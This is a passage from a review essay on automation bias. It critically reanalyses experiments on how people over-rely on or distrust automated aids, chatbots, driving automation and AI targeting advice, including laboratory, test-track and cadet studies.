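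Students with the program missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3%, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). Those with the program also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The figure for unaided students in the third row is calculated by subtraction.

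| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Over all 100 events, students with the aid did better than those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the planted errors. The abstract of the published paper says that people without the aid outperformed those who had it, but that is true only of the events the aid got wrong.

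The aid alone was right on 88 events, so adding a student barely improved the result. This is a stronger criticism of the students than their error rate. A student who followed the aid except when the map or gauges contradicted it, and who watched for events the aid didn't announce, could have come close to 100.

When asked afterwards, the students underestimated the aid. On average they guessed that it had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. They had probably noticed some of its failures by then, so they may have trusted it more at the start. Still, a belief that machines are infallible poorly explains why they kept missing events the aid failed to announce, since they thought it missed about a fifth of all events.

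Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that "over-reliance" is a misleading name for many errors people make with computer support, because several different mechanisms produce them and training does not address them all. In Skitka's experiment, for example, students who missed unannounced events while busy with a joystick may have learned to look at the gauges when the program announced something, a reasonable way to divide attention if the announcements nearly always come. Following the program's wrong instructions is harder to excuse, because those instructions included which gauge or part of the map to look at. A count of wrong button presses cannot show why students made this error. Some probably pressed the button without looking, while others may have looked and not taken in what they saw, or seen the conflict and followed the program anyway.

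Skitka ran the task again with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Both errors recurred at somewhat lower rates, averaging 1.85 missed unannounced events and 3.25 wrong instructions followed, out of 6 each. Adding a second person made no significant difference. If two people who each miss 31% of the unannounced events watched independently, together they would miss only about 10%, so the result fits diffused responsibility. But the second person also had a sheet of multiplication problems to work through, so divided attention explains the result about as well.

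### Losing trust, and the form of the advice

People can also abandon an aid too soon. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) showed students photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also indicated whether a soldier was present. Across three studies, students initially expected the aid to be reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when this was unwarranted.

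Dzindolet's result is close to what the perfect automation schema predicts, but it differs from Skitka's, in which students kept following an aid they thought mediocre. The tasks may explain the difference. It is fairly easy to judge one photograph without an aid, but a person flying with a joystick while watching gauges has a strong reason to keep using one. Dzindolet's result also gives reason for caution about explanations, which changed how much students relied on the aid but did not ensure that they relied on it in the right cases.

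In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), eighteen participants had to decide as quickly as possible which enemy to engage and with which friendly unit. One version of the aid only set out the relevant information, while three others recommended engagements. The aid was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

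People decided faster when the aid was correct. With the 80% aid, errors reduced accuracy more when it recommended a decision than when it only presented information. With the 60% aid, errors reduced accuracy in both cases. A likely reason for the difference is that a recommendation lets a person skip comparing the options, while a list of distances does not. Rovira and colleagues advised designers who cannot guarantee reliable recommendations to provide information instead, or tools for inspecting the raw data. Eighteen people is a small sample for comparing so many versions, so the direction of the effect deserves more weight than its size. For the targeting officer from the first section, this advice would mean showing how old the pictures are and who last confirmed the phone's owner, not just a label that calls the house a command post.

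### AI assistants that give wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) replaced the scripted aid with a chatbot. Their three experiments at the Wharton School had a total of 1,372 participants and used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost $1.10 together, and the notebook costs $1 more than the pen. Most people immediately think the pen costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

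Participants with the assistant could open GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, beside each puzzle but did not have to use it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short justification each time.

In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people with the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Wharton's own summary (Wharton Executive Education, 2026) describes these differences as the effects of consulting the assistant, but they are averages over all puzzles, including those where people didn't consult it. If the assistant made no difference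 on those, then on the puzzles where people did consult it, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points and its right answers raised accuracy by about 46.

These figures are a better guide to the harm than the 79.8%. The assistant's wrong answer was the one the puzzle already suggested, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. Many who gave the assistant's wrong answer would presumably have made the same error without it. Shaw and Nave call uncritically adopting an AI's answer "cognitive surrender", but their measure also includes anyone who thought about the puzzle, reached the wrong answer themselves and then saw that the assistant gave the same one.

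Participants did not know that the experimenters had made the chatbot wrong about half the time, and someone who expects to solve fewer than half the puzzles has good reason to defer to a chatbot that is usually right about such things. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy. Even with the added errors, people who had the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, against 46% without it. But their confidence rose roughly twice as much as their accuracy, from 65% to 77%. A related paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

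The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Time pressure did not make people follow the assistant's wrong answers more often. Participants with the time limit followed 72.3% of them, against 74.6% for those without it, and opened the assistant slightly less. The limit reduced unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%, partly because running out of time counted as an error.

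Time pressure made the assistant's errors harder to correct. When Shaw and Nave pooled their experiments, they found that people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and supplied the right one in only 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points fewer than otherwise. Cases in which people rejected the wrong answer but still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%. Shaw and Nave interpret this as more surrender and report an odds ratio of 3.19. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88, where 1 would mean no effect, so the size of the change is very uncertain. The ratio also compares following the assistant with *correctly* overriding it, so it rises when people get worse at the puzzles, even if they defer no more than before. The practical result may be just as bad for a hurried officer, but the remedy would be different, because an officer can distrust the software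 and still not find the right answer.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, about half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the comparison group, but still followed more than half of them. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. Their sensitivity, as defined in the previous section, was about 1.2, compared with about 0.3, so they were much better at telling when the assistant was wrong. Because the same participants received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

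### Carrying the results out of the laboratory

Planted failures are far more frequent than most real ones. Even the better program in the 1993 experiment failed every five minutes, Skitka's aid was wrong on 12 events in 100, and Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong about half the time. Each failure that people notice reminds them to check, so these experiments may understate how inattentive someone becomes after months with a system that works. Realistic rates are hard to study because an aid that failed once in 10,000 events would fail for only about one in every hundred of Skitka's students. An experimenter can instead plant a single failure late in a long session, but then gets only one observation from each participant.

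Low stakes probably push the results the other way, toward more overtrust. A student who missed a gauge lost nothing, and an online worker who wants to finish a survey has reason to accept a plausible answer. Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests that consequences and feedback matter a great deal. But professionals with more to lose may also overtrust automation. Aviation Today reported that nearly all the airline pilots in one simulator study shut down an engine in response to a false fire warning.

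The effect of practice is harder to predict. Participants in the early experiments practised for about ten minutes. In the gauge experiment, the gap between the groups widened over two hours, so more experience with a steady machine may make people worse at supervising it. Shaw and Nave's paid participants had seven puzzles and did much better, but they got feedback on every answer within seconds, which few people who supervise real automation do.

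## Driving and flight simulators and test tracks

In a simulator or on a test track, people steer, brake and watch a road, or fly an aircraft, which is closer to real driving or flying than a laboratory task such as pressing a key when a gauge drifts. The experimenter can stage emergencies, such as a stopped lorry ahead, that would be irresponsible to create in traffic. Every participant meets the same hazard at the same distance, and cameras and sensors record the response.

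Eye movements show how much of the time a driver watches the road. Time to collision, the gap to an obstacle divided by the closing speed, shows how much time was left when the driver acted. Collisions are the simplest measure but a crude one, because a driver who brakes early and one who barely misses the obstacle both count as safe.

Studies of conditional automation usually measure takeover time. *From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025), a simulator study from South Korea, measures it from the car's request to the driver's first input on the steering wheel, accelerator or brake. Other measures are needed too, because a driver can grab the wheel at once and still swerve into the next lane. With partial automation, the car may make no request, in which case experimenters have to time drivers from when the hazard comes into view.

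### A hazard in plain view

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments that Volvo Cars ran with 106 drivers. For *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues used video of the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments to time each driver's actions.

The drivers sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that seemed to drive itself around a rural-road track near Gothenburg. In fact, a safety driver in the back seat was secretly controlling it, a method known as a Wizard-of-Oz experiment. For half an hour the car followed another vehicle smoothly at up to 70 km/h.

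Sixteen of these drivers read instructions and the other 60 had classroom training. They learned that they had to supervise the car continuously, as in normal driving, and that it could not deal with everything, such as potholes and objects in the lane. They also knew that they could steer or brake at any time.

A test leader in the back watched each driver's eyes on video. Drivers who looked away for too long or too often got a message on the instrument panel telling them to watch the road, then a more insistent one if they ignored it. Thirty drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. They got a reminder after five seconds with their hands off and a sound after ten.

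As the car came over a crest, the drivers could see an object in their lane about 206 m, or 11 seconds, ahead. The object was an inflatable car for some drivers and a rubbish bag for others. The vehicle in front soon hid it again, then pulled out of the lane when the drivers were about 60 m, or three seconds, from it. Their own car did not brake or warn them.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. All but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. The table gives the collisions by group, calculated from the counts Pipkorn and colleagues report.

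| Group | Drivers | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Could take hands off | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Inflatable car in the lane | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Rubbish bag in the lane | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Middling trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

The drivers had enough time to avoid the object, but little to spare. At 70 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes hard can stop in about 56 m, and steering around the object takes less distance. Yet none of the 21 who crashed braked. About ten never began to steer, and seven never touched the wheel.

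### Why watching the road was not enough

Most of the drivers who crashed seem to have seen the object without understanding that the car would not avoid it. Afterwards, 95% of them said they had expected the car to deal with the object, despite instructions to the contrary. About three-quarters said they had not realised they needed to act, or had realised it too late. Victor and colleagues concluded that a driver's engagement is mainly a matter of understanding the need to act, which cameras and steering-wheel sensors cannot measure.

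The timings support this. High-trust drivers showed the first sign of surprise about 7.6 seconds before reaching the object, almost the same as low-trust drivers, at 7.3 seconds. But they began to steer only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers. At 70 km/h, the 0.8-second difference is about 16 m of road. The high-trust drivers apparently noticed something in good time but waited to see what the car would do.

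Pipkorn and colleagues attribute the delay to drivers' expectations. A driver steering by hand acts when the obstacle's image grows faster than expected, while one who expects the car to brake lets the image grow further before concluding that something is wrong. Drivers' limited ability to judge closing speed cannot explain the crashes into the inflatable car, because at 60 m the image of a car of normal width would be growing at about three times the threshold rate given earlier.

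High trust was not enough to cause a crash. Twenty-five high-trust drivers avoided the object. They tended to show surprise earlier than those who hit it, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Inattention probably contributed too. A separate analysis by Tivesten and colleagues found that about 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the previous half hour. Just before the object first came into view, drivers who went on to crash were looking at the road about 70% of the time, compared with about 86% for the others. Earlier inattention can therefore still affect a driver who looks at the hazard in the last seconds.

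The trust ratings are weaker evidence than the table suggests, because drivers gave them after the event. Drivers who had just hit a balloon had a reason to say that the car should have stopped, and those who had swerved around it had just seen that the car would not. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association. They also cite a simulator experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), which tried to raise or lower trust by varying how the system was introduced, and found that higher trust led to more collisions. This makes it more likely that trust was a cause of the crashes and not only a justification that drivers gave afterwards.

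None of the 76 drivers approached the object while driving manually, so the experiments cannot show how many would have hit it without the automation. The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared manual and partially automated driving, using different hazards. Drivers supervising partial automation made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than manual drivers, and with less time left before a collision. Most of the manual drivers acted before a hazard had fully developed. Some of the delay therefore comes from using the automation, not just from the difficulty of the hazard.

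The finding about hands is less certain than the one about eyes. Holding the wheel did not make drivers steer earlier, and collision rates were similar, at 30% when drivers were required to hold it and 26% when they were not. But the experiments had so few drivers that they could have missed a reduction of 15 percentage points. Hands on the wheel may also matter more when the steering is at fault. Pipkorn and colleagues mention an experiment by Llaneras and colleagues in which drivers who ignored reminders to watch the road were then required to hold the wheel, and more of them responded when the car drifted out of its lane.

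A person watched the drivers' eyes throughout, which was in some ways better supervision than most cars provide. Any of the 76 drivers who looked away too much got a reminder, so nobody knows how many would have crashed without reminders. Attention warnings can still be worth having, but these experiments show that a driver who passes an eye-tracking camera's attention test may not be ready to intervene.

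### Pilots and a false fire warning

Airline pilots, unlike most drivers, rehearse emergencies in simulators throughout their careers. Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues studied them in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998). Pilots qualified on aircraft with computerised cockpits flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed to carry out their commands, creating opportunities for omission errors. It also once displayed a false engine-fire message that the other instruments did not support.

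As mentioned in the previous section, nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Many later remembered other signs of a fire that the simulator had never shown. This is a reason for caution about any participant's later account of a decision, including the accounts of the test-track drivers who said they had expected their car to brake.

Experience did not make the pilots immune to a wrong warning, but no novices flew the same flights, so the study cannot show whether experience reduced the number of errors. The pilots are also hard to compare with Skitka's students, because pilots are trained to treat a fire warning as true. That training makes sense because an airliner can fly on with one engine shut down, while an unchecked engine fire may destroy it. Even a pilot who thinks a warning is probably false may be right to act on it, unless a glance at the engine's other readings would settle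 the question. In this case a glance would have helped a good deal, so the pilots can still be faulted for the shutdowns.

Mosier and her colleagues also told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. Since the experimenters did not assign that feeling, careful pilots may simply both check more and feel more responsible.

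### How trust changes during a drive

The test-track drivers rated their trust only once, after the event. Other experimenters have asked for repeated ratings during a session to see whether people adjust their trust to what the car does.

*From Overtrust to Distrust* reports on 26 students, with an average age of 23, who used conditional automation in a desktop simulator. While the car drove, they tapped targets on a tablet and tried to score as highly as possible. The car issued four takeover requests, for a broken-down vehicle, roadworks, a motorway exit and a jaywalking pedestrian. The students filled in a nine-item trust questionnaire after a practice drive and again after each request.

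The students' trust rose at first and then levelled off, with a slight, non-significant dip after the pedestrian, so they did not move from overtrust to distrust as the paper's title suggests. Between the practice drive and the third request, trust rose by 1.37 points on a seven-point scale among students who had started below the middle of the group, and by 0.69 among those who had started above it. The paper interprets this as calibration, but part of the difference probably comes from how the groups were formed. People whose first score was unusually low tend to score higher the next time even if nothing has changed. The car also requested help whenever it was needed, so rising trust was reasonable and the experiment could not detect overtrust.

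Students who trusted the car more also tapped more targets (correlation 0.43). The paper gives a probability below 0.001 of seeing such a correlation by chance, but for 26 independent people it would be about 0.03. The calculation seems to have counted repeated measurements of the same students as if they came from different people. Takeover time did not differ between students who began with high trust and those who began with low trust. It also did not change clearly from the first request to the last, although the data are compatible with a slowing of up to about half a second, or 13 m at 100 km/h.

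Drivers' trust in an automated car falls when it malfunctions, but often recovers quickly. In simulator experiments where the car suddenly malfunctioned once and pulled over by itself, trust dropped by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale and had recovered by the time the car completed another uneventful overtaking manoeuvre. The quick recovery was reasonable, since the car had handled its own failure safely. Drivers who had learned beforehand what might cause a malfunction, and had practised one, showed no significant drop, although their groups had only about a dozen people each, so a small drop could have gone undetected. The explanation seems to have kept the surprise from lowering their trust, which is useful for acceptance but does not show that they would have intervened any better.

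In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) had 72 volunteers each take four simulated drives of about five minutes at the University of California, Los Angeles. They analysed data from the 50 volunteers whose sessions ran as intended. On every drive, the car began to follow the vehicle in front too closely, cutting its safety margin from more than 7 seconds to 3.5. On two of the drives a warning told the driver to brake, and on the other two the car gave no sign of a problem.

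After drives in light traffic, trust averaged 4.96 out of 7 with the warning and 3.89 without it. In heavy traffic the figures were 4.35 and 3.89. The warning accounted for a large part of the variation in trust (partial eta-squared of 0.375), and the amount of traffic for much less (0.086). Drivers therefore trusted the same car, with the same fault, more when it warned them of the fault, which is sensible because a driver can respond to a warning.

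The whole session also lowered people's trust in automated cars in general. The share who agreed that they would feel safe in one fell from 74% to 28%. Trust fell clearly on eight of the twelve questions, with effect sizes between 0.49 and 0.74 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Correa-Jullian and colleagues count ten significant changes, but two of those had an effect size of zero. The study had no comparison group whose car worked properly, so some of the fall may have come from spending an hour and a half in a simulator rather than from the tailgating.

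These sessions suggest that people revise their trust quickly and mostly in the right direction, at least when they can see what the car is doing. The results are more encouraging than those of the early gauge-monitoring experiments, in which people with a steady program seemed to form a view and keep it. But tailgating is a fault that drivers can see. The Volvo drivers had half an hour in which nothing went wrong, so they had no evidence that would lead them to revise their trust.

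### Whether trust scores predict what drivers do

Trust scores seem to be related to what people pay attention to while the car is working. The students in Pohang who trusted the car more got more done on their tablets, and the more trusting drivers in the experiment by Manchon and colleagues watched the road less. In both studies, the car was supposed to allow drivers to take their attention off the road.

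The link between trust and takeover time is much less consistent. *From Overtrust to Distrust* reviews earlier experiments, some of which found that people with higher trust took over more slowly, while others found no reliable difference. Despite its title, the UCLA paper reports neither takeover times nor crashes and leaves both for later work.

One likely reason for the mixed results is that a takeover request with a loud tone and a spoken message interrupts trusting drivers about as well as sceptical ones, and both then know what to do. Without a request, drivers have to decide for themselves that the car has reached its limit, and trusting it to cope can delay them. On the test track, where there was no request, the difference between high and low trust was large. Pipkorn and colleagues expect a warning in the same situation would bring earlier responses, but they did not test this.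 If they are right, trust matters most with partial automation, where drivers have to detect more of the problems themselves.

### Misunderstanding the car on a public road

Experimenters can get closer to ordinary driving by putting the hidden driver on a real road. *Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 16 drivers aged 23 to 70 on a city highway in Gothenburg. The drivers, who all owned cars with adaptive cruise control, spent about 45 minutes in a Volvo that offered two kinds of automation. The partial automation was Volvo's own, while a person in the back seat simulated conditional automation using concealed controls. The conditional mode was available only on certain stretches, in free-flowing traffic at up to 80 km/h. The researchers explained both systems before the drive, filmed the drivers and asked them to think aloud during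 it, and interviewed them afterwards.

Novakazi and colleagues recorded 64 errors of use. Thirty-seven were actions that the situation did not call for, such as trying to switch on the conditional automation where it was not available. They call these errors of commission, but most are not commission errors in the sense used here, because no system had given wrong advice. In another 25 cases, drivers were confused about which system was on or what it did. In the remaining two, drivers who had to take over moved their hands on the wheel instead of pressing the buttons, apparently thinking that the car had failed to detect their grip.

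The confusion led to both too much reliance and too little. One driver let go of the wheel with only partial automation on. Others kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road while the conditional automation was driving, and so got little benefit from it. Some believed they were legally responsible whatever the car was doing. Another driver thought anyone who trusted the car could use it "almost anywhere", although the briefing had limited the more advanced system to the highway.

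Each driver used two displays, an older one and one that the researchers had redesigned to make the driver's responsibilities clearer. The researchers recorded 31 errors with the older display and 33 with the redesigned one. Novakazi and colleagues conclude that the problem is largely what people already believe when they get in, from their own cars or from the media, and that a better display alone cannot correct it. The interviews make this plausible. One driver wanted to use the conditional automation in the city because they had read that it worked well there.

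The counts are weak evidence for anything more precise. Five drivers made all 37 of the unneeded actions, so one or two different recruits could have changed the comparison between the displays. The researchers also relied on their own judgment to decide which belief lay behind each error. They attributed 11 errors to drivers' trust in the car in particular situations, but did not measure trust with a questionnaire, so the study cannot show that trust predicted the errors. Its more useful result is that half the drivers could not reliably tell apart two systems that had been explained to them the same day. Such drivers may over-rely on a car because they are wrong about which system is driving, even if they do not overestimate what the car can do.

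### What a staged drive leaves out

People who volunteer for a driving experiment expect something to happen. This should make them more alert than on an ordinary drive, so the true rate of missed hazards should be higher than the rate measured in experiments. But they also expect the experimenter to keep them safe. The Volvo drivers had two members of staff in the back seat, and the obstacle in front of them was inflatable or made of rubbish. Some of those who waited for the car to act may have been trusting Volvo not to let a volunteer crash, a reasonable belief on a test track that would be dangerous on a motorway. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge the lack of realism and point out that more realism would put participants at risk.

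Simulators remove the danger, so people may take risks that they would not take in a car. Sessions are also short. Half an hour is enough for trust to grow, but only observation on public roads can show the effects of months of daily use.

A surprise yields only one observation per person, as in the laboratory, and here that observation is only a yes or a no. This is the hardest limit to get around. For 21 crashes among 76 drivers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 39%. If a new warning would halve a crash rate of 28%, an experimenter would need roughly 130 drivers with the warning and 130 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. That is about two and a half times as many drivers as in all three Volvo experiments combined. Repeating the event, as the researchers in Pohang and Los Angeles did, gives more data from each person, but each repeat measures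 how people respond to a failure they have reason to expect.

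## Experiments on AI advice in military targeting

Experiments on targeting use on-screen pictures, video clips or descriptions of strikes, because researchers can't order a real air strike to see whether an officer questions the software that recommended it. Participants therefore know that nobody will die. The results appear to conflict. In some experiments, people gave up correct answers because a machine gave different ones. In others, soldiers trusted a machine less than a human analyst or ignored its advice.

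The results conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. When a task has a right answer, they can see whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice. When people only approve or refuse a strike described to them, the researchers learn how willing people are to act on a machine's advice, but not whether they were right to do so.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment using a task with a right answer. It surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft with some features partly or completely hidden.

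In most rounds, participants then got a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. They randomized whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time regardless of how they described the adviser.

People switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts about half of all first answers, so if people rarely switched when the adviser agreed with them, they switched nearly half the time when it disagreed.

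Horowitz and Kahn examined how this depended on people's background in AI, which they scored from a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience. They expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject are overconfident about it. They predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would be wary of it, people who knew a little would rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot would rely on it about the right amount. The fitted curve has this shape, with the predicted rate of switching on AI advice rising from 20% for people with the least background to 25%, then falling to 16% for those with the most.

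The evidence for the fall is weak. The published regression coefficients, starting from 20%, give 16% only at a background score of 1.0, but the highest score in the summary statistics is 0.86. At that score they give about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, and only 25 people in the survey answered both quiz questions correctly. The survey suggests that people with a moderate background in AI switch more than people with very little, but it provides much weaker evidence about experts.

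The curve also can't show who relied on the AI too much, because it counts every switch the same, whether the advice was good or bad. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 right answers out of five, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser supposedly trained for the job. Participants seem to have understood this, since those who got every practice round right switched their answers on the AI's advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every one wrong.

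An appendix to the paper has better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. Among people who had done poorly during practice, those with little background in AI switched from a wrong answer to a right one about as often as the reverse. For those with a lot of background, nearly 70% of the switches between right and wrong answers were improvements. This suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at telling good advice from bad, although again few people had a strong background.

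People switched their answers most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst. They preferred the AI only when both advisers were still in training.

### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues found much more deference. They ran two experiments, one with 135 undergraduates in a laboratory and one with 423 adults online. Each participant saw eight aerial pictures of buildings, each marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies and shown for 0.65 seconds. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

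A robot then gave its opinion. The participant answered again and finally decided whether to fire a missile. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The robot told participants that it could analyse the pictures but might make mistakes. In fact, it followed a script that agreed with the participant in half of the trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of who was right.

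When the robot disagreed with them, students changed their answers 58.3% of the time and online participants 67.3% of the time. They changed their minds about firing the missile at similar rates, 61.9% and 66.7%. Accuracy in these trials fell from 72.1% to 53.8% among students and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. When the robot agreed, people almost always kept their answers, so accuracy over all trials fell by about half as much, roughly 9 points for students and 12 online.

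Acting on random disagreement makes a person who is usually right less accurate. A student who was right 72% of the time would have been wrong to change their answer in 72% of the disagreements. The students had some sense of which answers were weak, since their average scores imply that they changed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. This calculation does not work for the online averages, which imply that people gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, while the paper's regression shows the opposite.

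Whether these people over-relied on the robot depends on what they could reasonably believe about it. The online participants rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. If the robot had been right 80% of the time, a student with no idea which of their own answers were weak would have done best by following it in every disagreement. Following it was therefore fairly sensible given what participants believed, but that belief rested on little more than the robot's description of itself and one practice trial in which it agreed with them. The experiment is a good example of overtrust, but a less clear example of people ignoring evidence in front of them.

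The participants had almost no chance to discover their mistake, because nobody told them whether they had been right. The robot disagreed with them in six of the twelve trials. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with a typical student in about four, and very few people would notice the difference.

The experiments had no human adviser, so they can't show that people deferred because the adviser was a machine. Uncertain people often defer to a confident colleague too. If a participant stuck to an answer, the talking humanoid robot repeated its objection before the missile decision. This pressure explains little of the deference, because people changed their answers in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain device that showed its opinion only in a text box, compared with 67.9% with the humanoid.

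Holbrook and colleagues state that their task does not resemble military target identification. It tests memory, and participants could not look at the marked picture again, whereas a targeting officer can sometimes ask for another picture or a second opinion. The experiments most closely resemble the officer's situation when there is no time to ask or no second source.

Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that it may be harder to persuade people to cause harm than to refrain from it. If so, the same person could accept AI advice to hold fire but resist AI advice to strike.

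### Cadets compared with the public

Neither experiment tested soldiers. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They recruited them by emailing 529 cadets on a compulsory course and offering a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

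The main analysis covers the five easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer from the wing taper, wing tips and tail. Because participants could have checked the AI's advice against these features, the researchers counted switching to a wrong answer on that advice as automation bias. They counted failing to take correct advice as algorithm aversion.

Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier AI rounds and the public in 9.0%. These percentages understate how often people follow wrong advice when they receive it, because they include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues also fitted a regression to the wrong-advice rounds alone, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and background and attitudes to AI. They estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0–21.3%).

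The cadets clearly did better. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training is a likely reason, though they say they can't prove it. The data do not rule out at least three other explanations.

The cadets identified the aircraft correctly in 77% of practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public. Each round had two possible answers, so guessing would get about 50% right. A person has to recognize the aircraft to know when the AI is wrong. The cadets may therefore have resisted bad advice because they knew aircraft shapes or paid more attention to the guide, rather than because they understood AI.

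The regression includes practice scores, but this does not solve the problem. Five rounds are a very rough test of skill, and somebody who would be right 77% of the time in the long run could easily score three or five out of five. Skill also has two opposite effects on this error. In a two-way choice, wrong advice can only mislead a person whose first answer was right, so skilled people have more chances to make the error, but they are less likely to make it each time. These effects can cancel out, so the regression's near-zero coefficient for practice scores does not show that skill was unimportant.

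The groups also answered three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft takes no knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably not changed much. The first point is right about people's unaided answers, but the experiment tests how people respond to advice from an AI, and by 2025 a student might well have spent two years catching a chatbot's mistakes. Among the public, people who agreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points. The cadets may have learned this caution at West Point, or from using chatbots, as most other students did. A survey of civilian students in the same month would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

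Motivation may also matter. The cadets were doing a task for their own course, about a job some of them might one day supervise. The public sample scored 52% despite having unlimited time and feedback after every answer, which suggests that many of them either didn't understand the task or weren't trying very hard.

The difference between cadets and the public probably has little to do with AI, because cadets switched answers less often whether the advice came from AI or a human analyst. Cadets switched in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, while the public switched in 12.1% and 11.1%. The difference between AI and human advice was not statistically significant in either group.

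The best evidence that the cadets were better calibrated than the public is their response to the adviser's description. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public switched at almost the same rate for both. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, so the comparisons are more reliable than the rates themselves.) Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible, but it did not help the cadets here because the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of the description.

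### A problem with the count of rejected advice

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45% of the easier AI rounds in both groups, far more often than automation bias. They conclude that people were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice, and that the cadets' training had not reduced this reluctance. Both conclusions probably result from a problem in how they counted cases.

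In the table below, the numbers of rounds and "aversion" cases come from the paper. The other figures assume that half of the advice was correct, as the random assignment implies.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Rounds with correct advice | about 796 | about 258 |
| Counted as algorithm aversion | 718 | 229 |
| "Aversion" as a share of correct-advice rounds | about 90% | about 89% |

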